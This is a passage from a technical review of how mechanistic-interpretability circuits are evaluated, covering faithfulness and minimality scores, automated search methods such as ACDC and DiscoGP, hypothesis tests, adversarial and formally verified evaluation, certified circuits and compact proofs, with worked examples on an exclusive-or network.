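|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The subset is needed because a backup head may make no difference until the name movers are gone. Every head in the circuit passed with a change of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference, which is a low bar.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But tests with random subsets easily showed that it was incomplete.

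The formulas do not always match the ideas behind them. Niels and Iván, two researchers in an AI safety training programme, describe a network in which node A does the whole task while two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Under zero ablation, removing either constant node alone makes the answer wrong, so the full network counts as minimal, although A alone performs just as well. The circuit containing only A and the +1 node is incomplete by the formula, but removing the +1 node makes it complete. Stricter versions of minimality, covered in a later section, test removing several nodes together.

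### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It takes the graph G, a set of prompts x, an altered prompt x′ for each, and a threshold τ. To test a subgraph C, it runs the model on x but gives every edge outside C the value that the edge has on x′. It then compares the two sets of output probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. We can write D(C) for the average divergence between the whole model and C. The steps are:

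1. Start with C equal to G.
2. Order the nodes from output to input.
3. At each node, take its incoming edges one at a time and compute D with that edge removed from C.
4. If D rises by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
5. After the last node, return C.

The threshold τ applies to each step, not to the total increase in D. D starts at zero, so after n removals it is below nτ, a bound that can be large when n is in the tens of thousands. The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm tries a node's parents, as Conmy and colleagues observed in one case.

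In the exclusive-or network, the circuit ACDC finds depends on the altered input x′. This example uses the three inputs in S′, measures D by average squared error because the output is not a probability, and sets τ to 0.1. The graph has four edges, two from U to v₁ and v₂ and two from v₁ and v₂ to the output. When x′ is (0, 0), replacing v₂ changes nothing, so ACDC removes both of its edges. Replacing v₁ with 0 makes every output 0, which gives an average squared error of ⅔, so ACDC keeps both of its edges. When x′ is (1, 1), replacing v₂ gives an error of 4 and replacing v₁ gives an error of 2, so ACDC keeps all four edges.

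Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges for this task. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges included all five types of component in the known circuit. In the indirect-object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference as its measure, because removing them improves that score. When it used KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

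It also did badly on the compiled transformers, but Miller and colleagues traced this to Conmy and colleagues having searched with resampled values while counting the edges needed under zero ablation as correct. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to define the correct edges and to search for them, and tested edges throughout, ACDC and two other methods recovered the known circuits perfectly.

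### Sheaves

A circuit found by patching always runs with realistic values in the rest of the network. Yu and colleagues tested whether such circuits work without those values. They used ACDC to find a circuit for identifying indirect objects, which had 2.45 percent of GPT-2 small's edges, and set all the other edges to zero. The circuit chose the right name in 51.6 percent of sentences, about as often as guessing would. An ACDC circuit for completing factual statements was right 0.1 percent of the time.

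A subgraph that can pass this test is called a sheaf. Chen and colleagues define a sheaf as a subgraph that contributes causally to the model's computation and also performs the task on its own, so f_C(x | C̄ = 0) must give the right answers. On S′, the exclusive-or network without v₂ is a sheaf, but it stops being one after the rewriting that adds 5 to the second neuron.

Yu and colleagues search for such subgraphs with a method called DiscoGP. It gives each edge a mask, which is 1 if the edge stays and 0 if it goes, and adjusts all the masks together by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. The quantity to minimise is

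L = L_faith + λ_c L_complete + λ_s L_sparse,

where the two λs set the relative weights. The first term falls as the subgraph assigns more probability to the model's own answer. The second falls as the complement, running alone, comes closer to guessing evenly. The third falls as the masks remove more edges. The second term replaces Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion with a single test, which is whether the rest of the network can still do the task when the circuit is gone.

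DiscoGP's subgraph kept 2.97 percent of the edges and gave the right name every time. The comparison with ACDC is uneven because DiscoGP searched for a subgraph that works when the rest of the network is replaced with zeros, while ACDC searched for one that works when it is replaced with patched values. ACDC's failure with zeros shows that its circuit depends on values from the rest of the network, but these could be constants unrelated to the names.

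A search over tens of thousands of edges may find a subgraph that can do the task with everything else set to zero, but in a way the full model does not rely on. Passing this test is therefore limited evidence of how the full model does the task. Chen and colleagues found several sheaves for this task with little overlap, as a later section describes.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues rescored the indirect-object circuit while changing one choice at a time. Their measure was the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

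100 × F(C) / F(G).

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, but they replaced whole nodes to get their score of 87 percent. Replacing edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Using resampled values gave lower scores than using averages, and replacing heads at every position also gave lower scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis keeps only the circuit's edges at their specified positions, and its median score was well above 100 percent.

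The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all the prompts and then took the ratio. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.05, or about 98 percent. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 50 and 2,000 percent, which average 1,025 percent. On the real data, averaging the per-prompt percentages also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

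In this example, the circuit doesn't match the model well on either prompt, but the first method makes it look almost perfect. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where the circuit agrees with the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

These results concern a single circuit under several tests. To choose between two circuits, a faithfulness score only has to rank the better one higher, but Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that it often fails to do so. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts. On another set, they measured how often the circuit's answer agreed with the model's or, for the year task, how often it was correct. They counted a pair as misranked if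 the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second test.

Among circuits found by ACDC and three other search methods, 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs were misranked, depending on the method. To check that the search methods were not responsible, Geng and colleagues also made candidates by swapping some components of known circuits for others. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among these candidates for each ablation used to compute the faithfulness score.

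| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Later year ("1517 to 15…") | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

The second test always used resampling, so the high figures for averages and zeros partly reflect disagreement between two kinds of ablation. They do not show that resampling is the right kind. The first column is better evidence against the scores, because both tests replaced values in the same way. When a pair was misranked there, the preferred circuit was only 1.2 to 4 percentage points worse on average. Some disagreement is also expected, since a small change in probabilities can alter the top answer while a larger change elsewhere can leave it the same.

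Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what they call context distortion. Some inputs to the kept components are replaced, so these components compute values they would not compute in the intact model, and a circuit may score well because it suits the altered inputs. When the researchers restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96. This supports their explanation for those cases, but the cases were selected, so the result does not show how often context distortion is the cause.

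### When a circuit outperforms its model

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied Wang and colleagues' criteria to a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. Each prompt contains short sentences labeled with one of two arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant and "bar" for unpleasant, and the model has to label one more. The score is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other. They replaced heads only at the final position, where the model produces its answer, so the test covers how the model reads out the answer but not how it stores the examples.

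The result again depended on the replacement values. With averages over ordinary text, the heads Gao and Gao had identified did no better than random heads or no heads at all. With values from matching prompts, a set of 79 heads kept what they describe as about 60 percent of the margin. Their resampling figures work out to 59 percent when the labels were rare words and 49 percent when they were common placeholders like "foo".

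A later, expanded circuit of 189 heads outperformed the intact model. The margin more than doubled, from about 1.14 to about 2.40 for rare words and from 0.55 to 1.44 for placeholders. Random sets of heads lowered the margin.

Such a result is possible because some components lower the margin of the correct answer. If one group of heads adds 3 to the margin and another subtracts 1, the full model has a margin of 2, and a circuit with only the first group has a margin of 3. Gao and Gao identified 24 heads in Qwen3-4B that lower the score of the most recent label, and ablating them nearly tripled the margin. Removing the remaining heads in the late layers raised the margin further, so many of the heads outside their 189 seem to have a similar effect.

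Whether a score of 150 percent is good depends on the purpose. It shows that the kept components are sufficient for the right answer under that ablation. But it is no closer a match to the model than 50 percent, and Wang and colleagues' formula scores the two equally because it takes the absolute difference. Other measures score them differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the benchmark *MIB* summarises faithfulness across circuit sizes in two ways. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards a circuit for exceeding the model, while the area between that curve and 1 penalises it.

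Gao and Gao call their circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. This is reasonable if "complete" means containing enough to produce the answer. But the omitted heads change the margin by more than the intact model's margin, so the circuit does not explain why the model is not more confident.

Overshooting can also come from the replacement values, as the different scores for the indirect-object circuit suggest. A circuit for the same kind of sentence can also overshoot in one model and undershoot in another. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) tests sentences that are ambiguous until a later word settles their structure. It reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for the circuit in a small Pythia model, where 1 is a perfect match, and only 0.23 for the circuit in Google's Gemma. Lowering the threshold for including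 components brought the Gemma circuit's faithfulness closer to 1, but slowly and with reversals.

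## Matching the model on samples, worst cases and whole regions of inputs

At the point (0.5, 0.5), the exclusive-or circuit with v₂ set to zero gives exactly the network's output, because v₂ is already 0 there. If both inputs rise slightly, v₂ becomes positive and the outputs differ. A circuit that matches the network on one input, or on a thousand, can still differ from it on others, so claims that a circuit matches a network vary in strength. The weakest claim is that the average error on a sample is small. A statistical test supports a claim about the distribution the sample came from. A bound on the error at the worst input rules out large errors even on rare inputs, and a proof over a region covers infinitely many inputs.

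### Measures and averages

Researchers compare a circuit with a model on one input by reducing two long lists of logits to a single number. One such measure, the logit difference, uses only two tokens. Suppose the model gives "Mary", "John" and "them" logits of 5, 2 and 0, while the circuit gives 5, 2 and 9. The logit difference between the names is 3 for both, but the circuit's top answer is "them".

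KL divergence takes every token into account. If P(t) is the probability the model gives to token t, and Q(t) is the probability the circuit gives it, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With only the three tokens above, the divergence is about 3.9. When the model is nearly certain of one token, the divergence is close to −ln Q for that token. A value of 0.7 then means that the circuit gives the token a probability of about one half, and a value of 7 means about one in a thousand.

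Faithfulness is usually an average of such numbers. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define it as the expected value over the task's inputs of a measure such as

|s(M(x)) − s(C(x))|,

where M is the model, C is the circuit and s is a score, such as the logit difference. Taking the absolute value on each input keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling, as they could in Wang and colleagues' score, but a large error can still disappear among small ones. If a circuit's error is 0.01 on 999 prompts and 10 on the next, the average is only 0.02.

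### Three hypothesis tests

An average error also needs a standard of comparison, since 0.02 may be large for one task and small for another. Shi and colleagues proposed three tests in which researchers assume the circuit is ideal and then look for evidence that it isn't.

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model. It rests on the argument that any difference between an ideal circuit and the model should be due to chance, so each should score higher about half the time. The circuit fails if the data show that the share of inputs on which it scores higher is more than 0.1 away from ½. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit passes if it scores 5 too high on half the inputs and 5 too low on the rest, but fails if it always scores 0.001 too high. A perfect copy would fail because it never scores higher than the model, so the test needs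 a separate rule for ties.

The independence test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the network. If the circuit alone performs the task, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores. The researchers measure the statistical dependence between the two, then shuffle one set of scores many times and measure the dependence after each shuffle. If the original dependence is stronger than nearly all those measured after shuffling, some information about the task must remain outside the circuit.

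For minimality, they remove one edge at a time and record how much the circuit's score changes. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges, which is probably useless. They count a circuit edge as unnecessary if they can conclude from the data that its effect is larger than that of a random edge less than 90 percent of the time.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six known circuits, two of them in transformers compiled from programs.

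| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and documentation circuits come from much smaller transformers trained for research. A circuit passes a test when the test finds no significant evidence against it, which can also happen when the test is too weak to detect a fault. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss faults, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

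A circuit that fails a stricter test can still have value. Shi and colleagues also ran a more lenient test, which compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of random subgraphs. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs with 90 percent of the model's edges. However, about 20 percent of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the later-year circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

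Testing a circuit by how much damage its removal causes proved less reliable. For the same two circuits, replacing all of the model's edges with values from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges, though this did not happen when replacing them with zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that measuring such damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

### The worst inputs in a sample

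None of these tests is designed to find the inputs on which a circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such inputs in three of the same circuits. It replaced everything outside each circuit with values from another prompt and measured the KL divergence from the full model on a million pairs of prompts. In matched pairs, the second prompt differed from the first only in details that matter for the task, such as names. Mixed pairs combined any original prompt with any altered one.

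| Task | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: maximum | Mixed: mean | Mixed: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

For the indirect-object circuit, the worst matched pair is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. If the model were certain of the right name, the circuit would give that name a probability of 55 percent at the mean of 0.59 and about one in 7,000 at the maximum of 8.83.

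The prompts that cause these failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob" with great confidence. Many of the worst prompts involve a necklace or a kiss, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic. They have not identified those parts, and some of the worst mixed pairs involve a basketball. The dataset has only eight objects, so other objects may cause worse failures.

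The mixed pairs are harder to interpret because the second, altered prompt can cause the error. In the documentation task, the model must name the next parameter of a Python function. Seven of the ten worst mixed pairs share one altered prompt, whose function has a parameter called "file", and the circuit often answers "file" even though the original prompt doesn't contain it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed pairs by arguing that the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit doesn't depend on the place or the object, so replacing them shouldn't harm the circuit's performance. This tests that explanation fairly, but more strictly than the circuit's discoverers did.

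The later-year circuit did much better. Its worst mixed pairs combine a late starting year, such as 1694, with an altered prompt ending in 01. A large divergence is expected for these pairs because the original prompt has few acceptable answers, while the altered prompt allows nearly any answer. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

The largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. To get an upper bound, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso bound a percentile instead. If we draw 1,049 independent inputs, we can be 95 percent confident that the sixth-largest error is at least as large as the true 99th percentile. It would be too small only if at most five of the sampled errors exceeded that percentile. Each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, so we expect about ten, and the binomial probability of five or fewer is just under 5 percent.

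This leaves the worst 1 percent of inputs without a bound. Bounding a higher percentile takes more samples, about 31,000 for the 99.9th at 99.9 percent confidence. But no sample can bound the maximum without further assumptions, because it can miss rare inputs. An input that comes up once in a million draws will almost certainly be missing from a sample of a thousand.

### Every point of a region

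When a task has a short list of inputs, checking each one gives a complete answer. Images are different because the brightness of a pixel can vary continuously, and even a tiny region contains infinitely many of them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines two guarantees for such regions. It starts from reference inputs x₁ to x_k and draws a box around each, containing every input whose coordinates all lie within ε of the reference. Let Z be the set of all points in these boxes. A circuit C with fixed replacement values α is input-robust, within a tolerance δ, if

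‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

The double bars measure the size of the difference between the two outputs. Here the input moves while the replacement values stay the same. For patching-robustness, the replacement values move while the input stays at a reference point:

‖f_C(x_j | C̄ = α) − f_G(x_j)‖ ≤ δ for every x_j and every α in H_C̄(Z).

The set H_C̄(Z) contains every list of values α that the parts outside the circuit take when the full network runs on an input from Z. It excludes combinations of values that no single run produces.

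We can work out both guarantees for the exclusive-or circuit without v₂ on a box around (0.5, 0.5) with ε no larger than 0.5. In this box, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε, so v₂ lies between 0 and 2ε. The network computes v₁ − 2v₂ and the circuit with v₂ set to zero computes v₁, so the error is 2v₂, which reaches its maximum of 4ε at the corner (0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε). For a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit is input-robust if ε is at most 0.025 and fails for any larger box, although it is exact on half of the box, including the centre. Replacing v₂ with ε instead of 0 halves the worst error to 2ε, but makes the circuit wrong by 2ε at the centre.

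For patching-robustness, the input stays at (0.5, 0.5), so v₁ is 1, and v₂ may take any value from 0 to 2ε. The output lies between 1 − 4ε and 1, so the worst error is again 4ε. If we also remove v₁ and keep only the output node, both replacement values come from the same nearby input z, so the circuit outputs f_G(z), which is between 1 − 2ε and 1. The worst error falls to 2ε, although the circuit now contains neither hidden neuron. The replacement values come from inputs almost identical to the original, so they already contain the answer. Patching-robustness over a small region is therefore weak evidence that the circuit itself computes that answer.

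### Comparing two networks in one query

To prove such guarantees for real networks, researchers use a verifier, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a failure condition. It tries either to prove that no input in the range meets the condition or to find one that does. Input-robustness is difficult to verify this way because it involves comparing two networks, and a verifier normally examines only one.

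*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, called a siamese encoding. Both halves receive the same input z, and in the circuit's half, the parts missing from the circuit are fixed at α. The combined network returns both outputs, and the circuit fails if they differ by more than δ.

The network and the circuit must receive the same input when a verifier compares them. In the exclusive-or box with ε = 0.025, the network's output ranges from 0.95 to 1. If we compared the network with an identical copy and knew only the output range of each, we could conclude only that their outputs differ by at most 0.05. With a shared input, a verifier can prove that the outputs are equal.

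For patching-robustness, the circuit half runs on the reference input x_j, and the full-network half runs on a point z from the region. Extra connections copy the values of the parts outside the circuit from the full-network half into the circuit half. The verifier then checks the circuit's output against f_G(x_j), which the researchers calculate beforehand.

The experiments use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which bounds the output with simpler linear functions and splits the problem into cases where these bounds are too loose. In the exclusive-or example, two cases are enough. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, v₂ is 0. Otherwise, v₂ is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The error is linear in each case, so its maximum lies at a corner of that case's region. But every ReLU neuron can double the number of cases. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all instances quickly. The researchers stopped most queries after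 45 seconds.

### What the proofs cost

The experiments used four small vision networks. Three classify images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth guides a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway (TaxiNet). The nodes were neurons in the MNIST network and, in the others, convolutional filters, which scan an image for a local pattern. To find each circuit, the researchers took three images, usually of one class, and started from the full network. They removed nodes one at a time, by setting them to zero, as long as the circuit still matched the full network.

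In the sampled version of this search, a circuit matched the network if its output for the correct class stayed within δ of the network's on the three images. In the verified version, its output had to stay within δ throughout the boxes around those images. The researchers then used the verifier to test the circuits from the sampled version on the same boxes. The table gives averages over about 100 circuits per dataset.

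| Dataset | Nodes in network | Sampled: nodes | Sampled: robust | Sampled: seconds | Verified: nodes | Verified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 180 |

All the verified circuits were robust because the method removes a node only when the verifier has proved that the circuit will still match the model. The comparison with sampled circuits is more informative. On CIFAR-10, fewer than half the sampled circuits were robust, and fewer than three extra filters on average were enough to guarantee robustness. The search for verified circuits took nearly 50 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for sampled ones.

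These rates depend on how the circuit's match to the network is measured. On MNIST, 73 percent of the sampled circuits were robust when the correct class had to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin, but 6 percent were when every output had to stay within 4 of the network's.

The results also depend on the size of the boxes. With ε = 0.005 on MNIST, 46 percent of the sampled circuits were robust, and the verified circuits averaged 14.5 neurons. With ε = 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the verified circuits averaged 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling ε from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average size of the verified circuits to 7.9 of 8 filters. A guarantee over a larger region can therefore require almost the whole network.

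In the patching experiments, the researchers used the verifier to test circuits they had found using zeros or averages as replacements. The percentages below are the shares of these circuits that were patching-robust.

| Dataset | Found with zeros | Found with averages |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% |

The CIFAR-10 figures leave out the 31 percent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. On MNIST, the verified circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for circuits found using zeros as replacement values and 19.2 for those found using averages. With ε = 0.005, the verified circuits shrank to 11.3 neurons. The exclusive-or example suggests that this is because a circuit can leave out many neurons when their replacement values come from nearly identical images, even if it would need those neurons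 when they were set to zero.

The largest of these networks has 72 filters, and the MNIST network has 10,479 weights. Verifiers can handle some larger image classifiers, but transformers remain difficult. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a verified three-edge circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. To make this possible, the researchers removed the model's normalisation after training and replaced some attention heads with short programs. The proof applies to this modified model and covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts.

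### When the dataset changes

All the guarantees so far concern a circuit that someone has already found. But the search itself depends on a dataset of examples, and a slightly different dataset may lead to a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this problem with a method that works with any search algorithm:

1. Make many random copies of the dataset, deleting each example with probability q.
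2. Run the search on each copy and record which nodes or edges it selects.
3. Include a component in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the copies, and exclude it if the search leaves it out in more than that share.
4. Abstain on the remaining components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers any change of up to r examples, where each insertion, deletion or substitution counts as one. The formula is

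r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log q⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. To see where it comes from, suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability qʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the search then receives the same data as before. The share of copies that include a given component can therefore fall by at most 1 − qʳ. If it was above τ, it stays above τ − 1 + qʳ, which is at least ½ whenever qʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. With the usual settings for images, q = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this holds for r = 1 but not for r = 2.

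Anani and colleagues state that the decision about each certified component stays the same within this distance. The argument above establishes only that a majority of the copies still agree with that decision. Suppose a search always selects a certain component unless one particular image is in the dataset. Without that image, the search selects the component on every copy. If someone adds the image, random deletion removes the image from only 60 percent of the copies, and the search selects the component on just those. That is a majority but less than 95 percent, so the method abstains and the component drops out of the circuit after a single edit.

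The experiments used 1,000 random copies for each circuit. In GPT-2 small, the method reached the same perfect accuracy on the indirect-object task as the search it was built on, with 12.9 percent of the edges instead of 30 percent. For the later-year task, it needed 1 percent of the edges instead of 4. Larger datasets allow more deletion and therefore a larger r, up to 59 in one case.

Anani and colleagues found a circuit in the image classifier ResNet-101 for each of 100 ImageNet classes. With the rest of the model set to zero, these circuits identified 95 percent of the images of their own classes, compared with 83 percent for ordinary circuits and 78 percent for the full model. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, their circuits identified 94 percent, ordinary circuits 60 percent and the full model 7 percent.

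As with Gao and Gao's circuit, outperforming the model does not mean matching it. The test also uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent. The guarantee does not cover faithfulness, so a stable circuit can still be unfaithful to the model.

### Proofs about the model's accuracy

Another approach tests an explanation by what it helps to prove about the full model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form "this model's accuracy is at least b". Running the model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is extremely long. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof without lowering b much.

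Such a proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with the given architecture, and the second is a record of running that program on the model's weights. Because the record is much longer than the theorem, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

Where an explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the proof has to assume the worst. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it replaces the unexplained parts with the values that do the most harm. For example, suppose the exclusive-or network runs on its four binary inputs and any output above 0.5 counts as 1. If we know only that v₂ lies between 0 and 1, the output v₁ − 2v₂ is certain to be right on (0, 0), where it can't be positive. On each of the other three inputs, some value of v₂ makes the answer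 wrong. We can therefore guarantee only 25 percent accuracy, although the true accuracy is 100 percent. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee in this framework, but it can make the guarantee too low to be useful.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP blocks, and their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The head attends more to larger numbers, with the weight growing by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this explanation into proofs.

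| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Full explanation, with refined bounds | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Full explanation, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. The second proof avoids checking them all because the head's output is a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, it must also be right on a sequence that mixes them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. In the last two proofs, the bounds also rely on these weights in the average depending almost entirely on the size of each number, which saves more work but makes the bounds looser.

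If low guarantees reflect faults in the explanation, models that fit the explanation better should get higher guarantees. Gross and colleagues found this pattern among their 151 models. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, fit accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. The table that determines the head's attention is the product of four matrices, and a very simple table approximates it well. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation, but the proof must then assume that the four errors combine in the worst way. The bound is then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices avoids the problem but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in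 practice, and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case.

Later work has used proofs to choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rearrangements of four objects. It converts its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and its own explanation gives higher guarantees with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method more generally because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. However, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and verified circuits still work only on small models, and that neither identifies one correct circuit for a task.

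## What the nodes and edges stand for

The definitions and tests described so far all take a graph as given and don't specify what its nodes should be. A circuit can only express distinctions that its graph contains. For example, if each attention head is a single node, no circuit can separate the inputs that determine where a head attends from the inputs it copies.

### Heads and MLP blocks

In the coarsest graphs in common use, each node is a whole attention head or MLP block. A node's value is the vector that the component adds to the residual stream at every position, and its function is everything the component computes. An edge means that one component's output is part of another's input.

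A circuit with few nodes in such a graph can still contain many weights. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit lists only 26 heads, but each head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, so together they have about 5 million. The circuit also keeps the 12 MLP blocks, which have another 57 million. Labels such as "name mover" summarise how a head behaves on one kind of sentence. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*, large components do many unrelated jobs across ordinary text, so a label that fits one task may not fit the next.

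A slightly finer graph splits each head's input into three, one each for the query, key and value that the head computes from the residual stream at every position. The match between the query at one position and the key at an earlier one determines how much weight the earlier position gets, and the values are the content the head moves.

The induction circuit shows why it helps to split each attention head's input into separate query, key and value nodes. After A B C A B, the induction head has to find C and copy it. The first-layer head's output affects the keys by marking C as the token that came after B, while the identity of C reaches the values directly from the embedding. In a graph with one node per head, both signals enter the same node, so the graph doesn't show that the first affects where the head attends and the second provides what it copies. Even after the split, each query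 is a long vector that may carry several kinds of information.

### Token positions

The same attention head may help at one token and do nothing relevant at the next. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) object in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that existing search methods treat a component as equally relevant everywhere in the text. If an edge raises the right answer's logit by 2 at one token and lowers it by 2 at another, its total effect is zero, so a search that adds up effects over the text would discard it.

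Giving each component a separate node at every position solves this problem. An edge then runs from a component at one position to a component at the same position or a later one. This also makes the graph larger, so for a 15-token sentence, GPT-2 small's 158 nodes become 2,370.

A position number refers to the same part of every prompt only if all the prompts have the same structure. One extra word at the start of a sentence shifts every name by one position. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into spans that play the same role in every example, and call this division a schema. For the indirect-object task, one span could be the first name and another the repeated name. Their circuits achieved a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than those from earlier methods, but each circuit applies only to prompts that fit the schema.

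Fine graphs have too many edges to patch one at a time, so researchers usually estimate the effects. Let m be the quantity of interest, such as a logit difference, and suppose patching changes a node's value from a to a′. Attribution patching estimates the effect as

(slope of m at a) × (a′ − a).

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that calculates slopes during training, give this estimate for every node at once.

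The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes between the two values. In the exclusive-or network, let s = x₁ + x₂ be a node, so that the output is s − 2·max(0, s − 1) for positive s. Changing s from 0.5 to 2 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, so the true effect is −0.5. The slope at 0.5 is 1, which gives an estimate of +1.5. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that takes more computation and averages the slope at ten points between the two values. In this example, it gives −0.6.

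### Neurons and learned features

MLP blocks are easy to divide into neurons, and each neuron's function is simple to write down, but its value is hard to interpret because many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many of them.

Marks and colleagues instead use features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of fixed directions. It splits a vector x into

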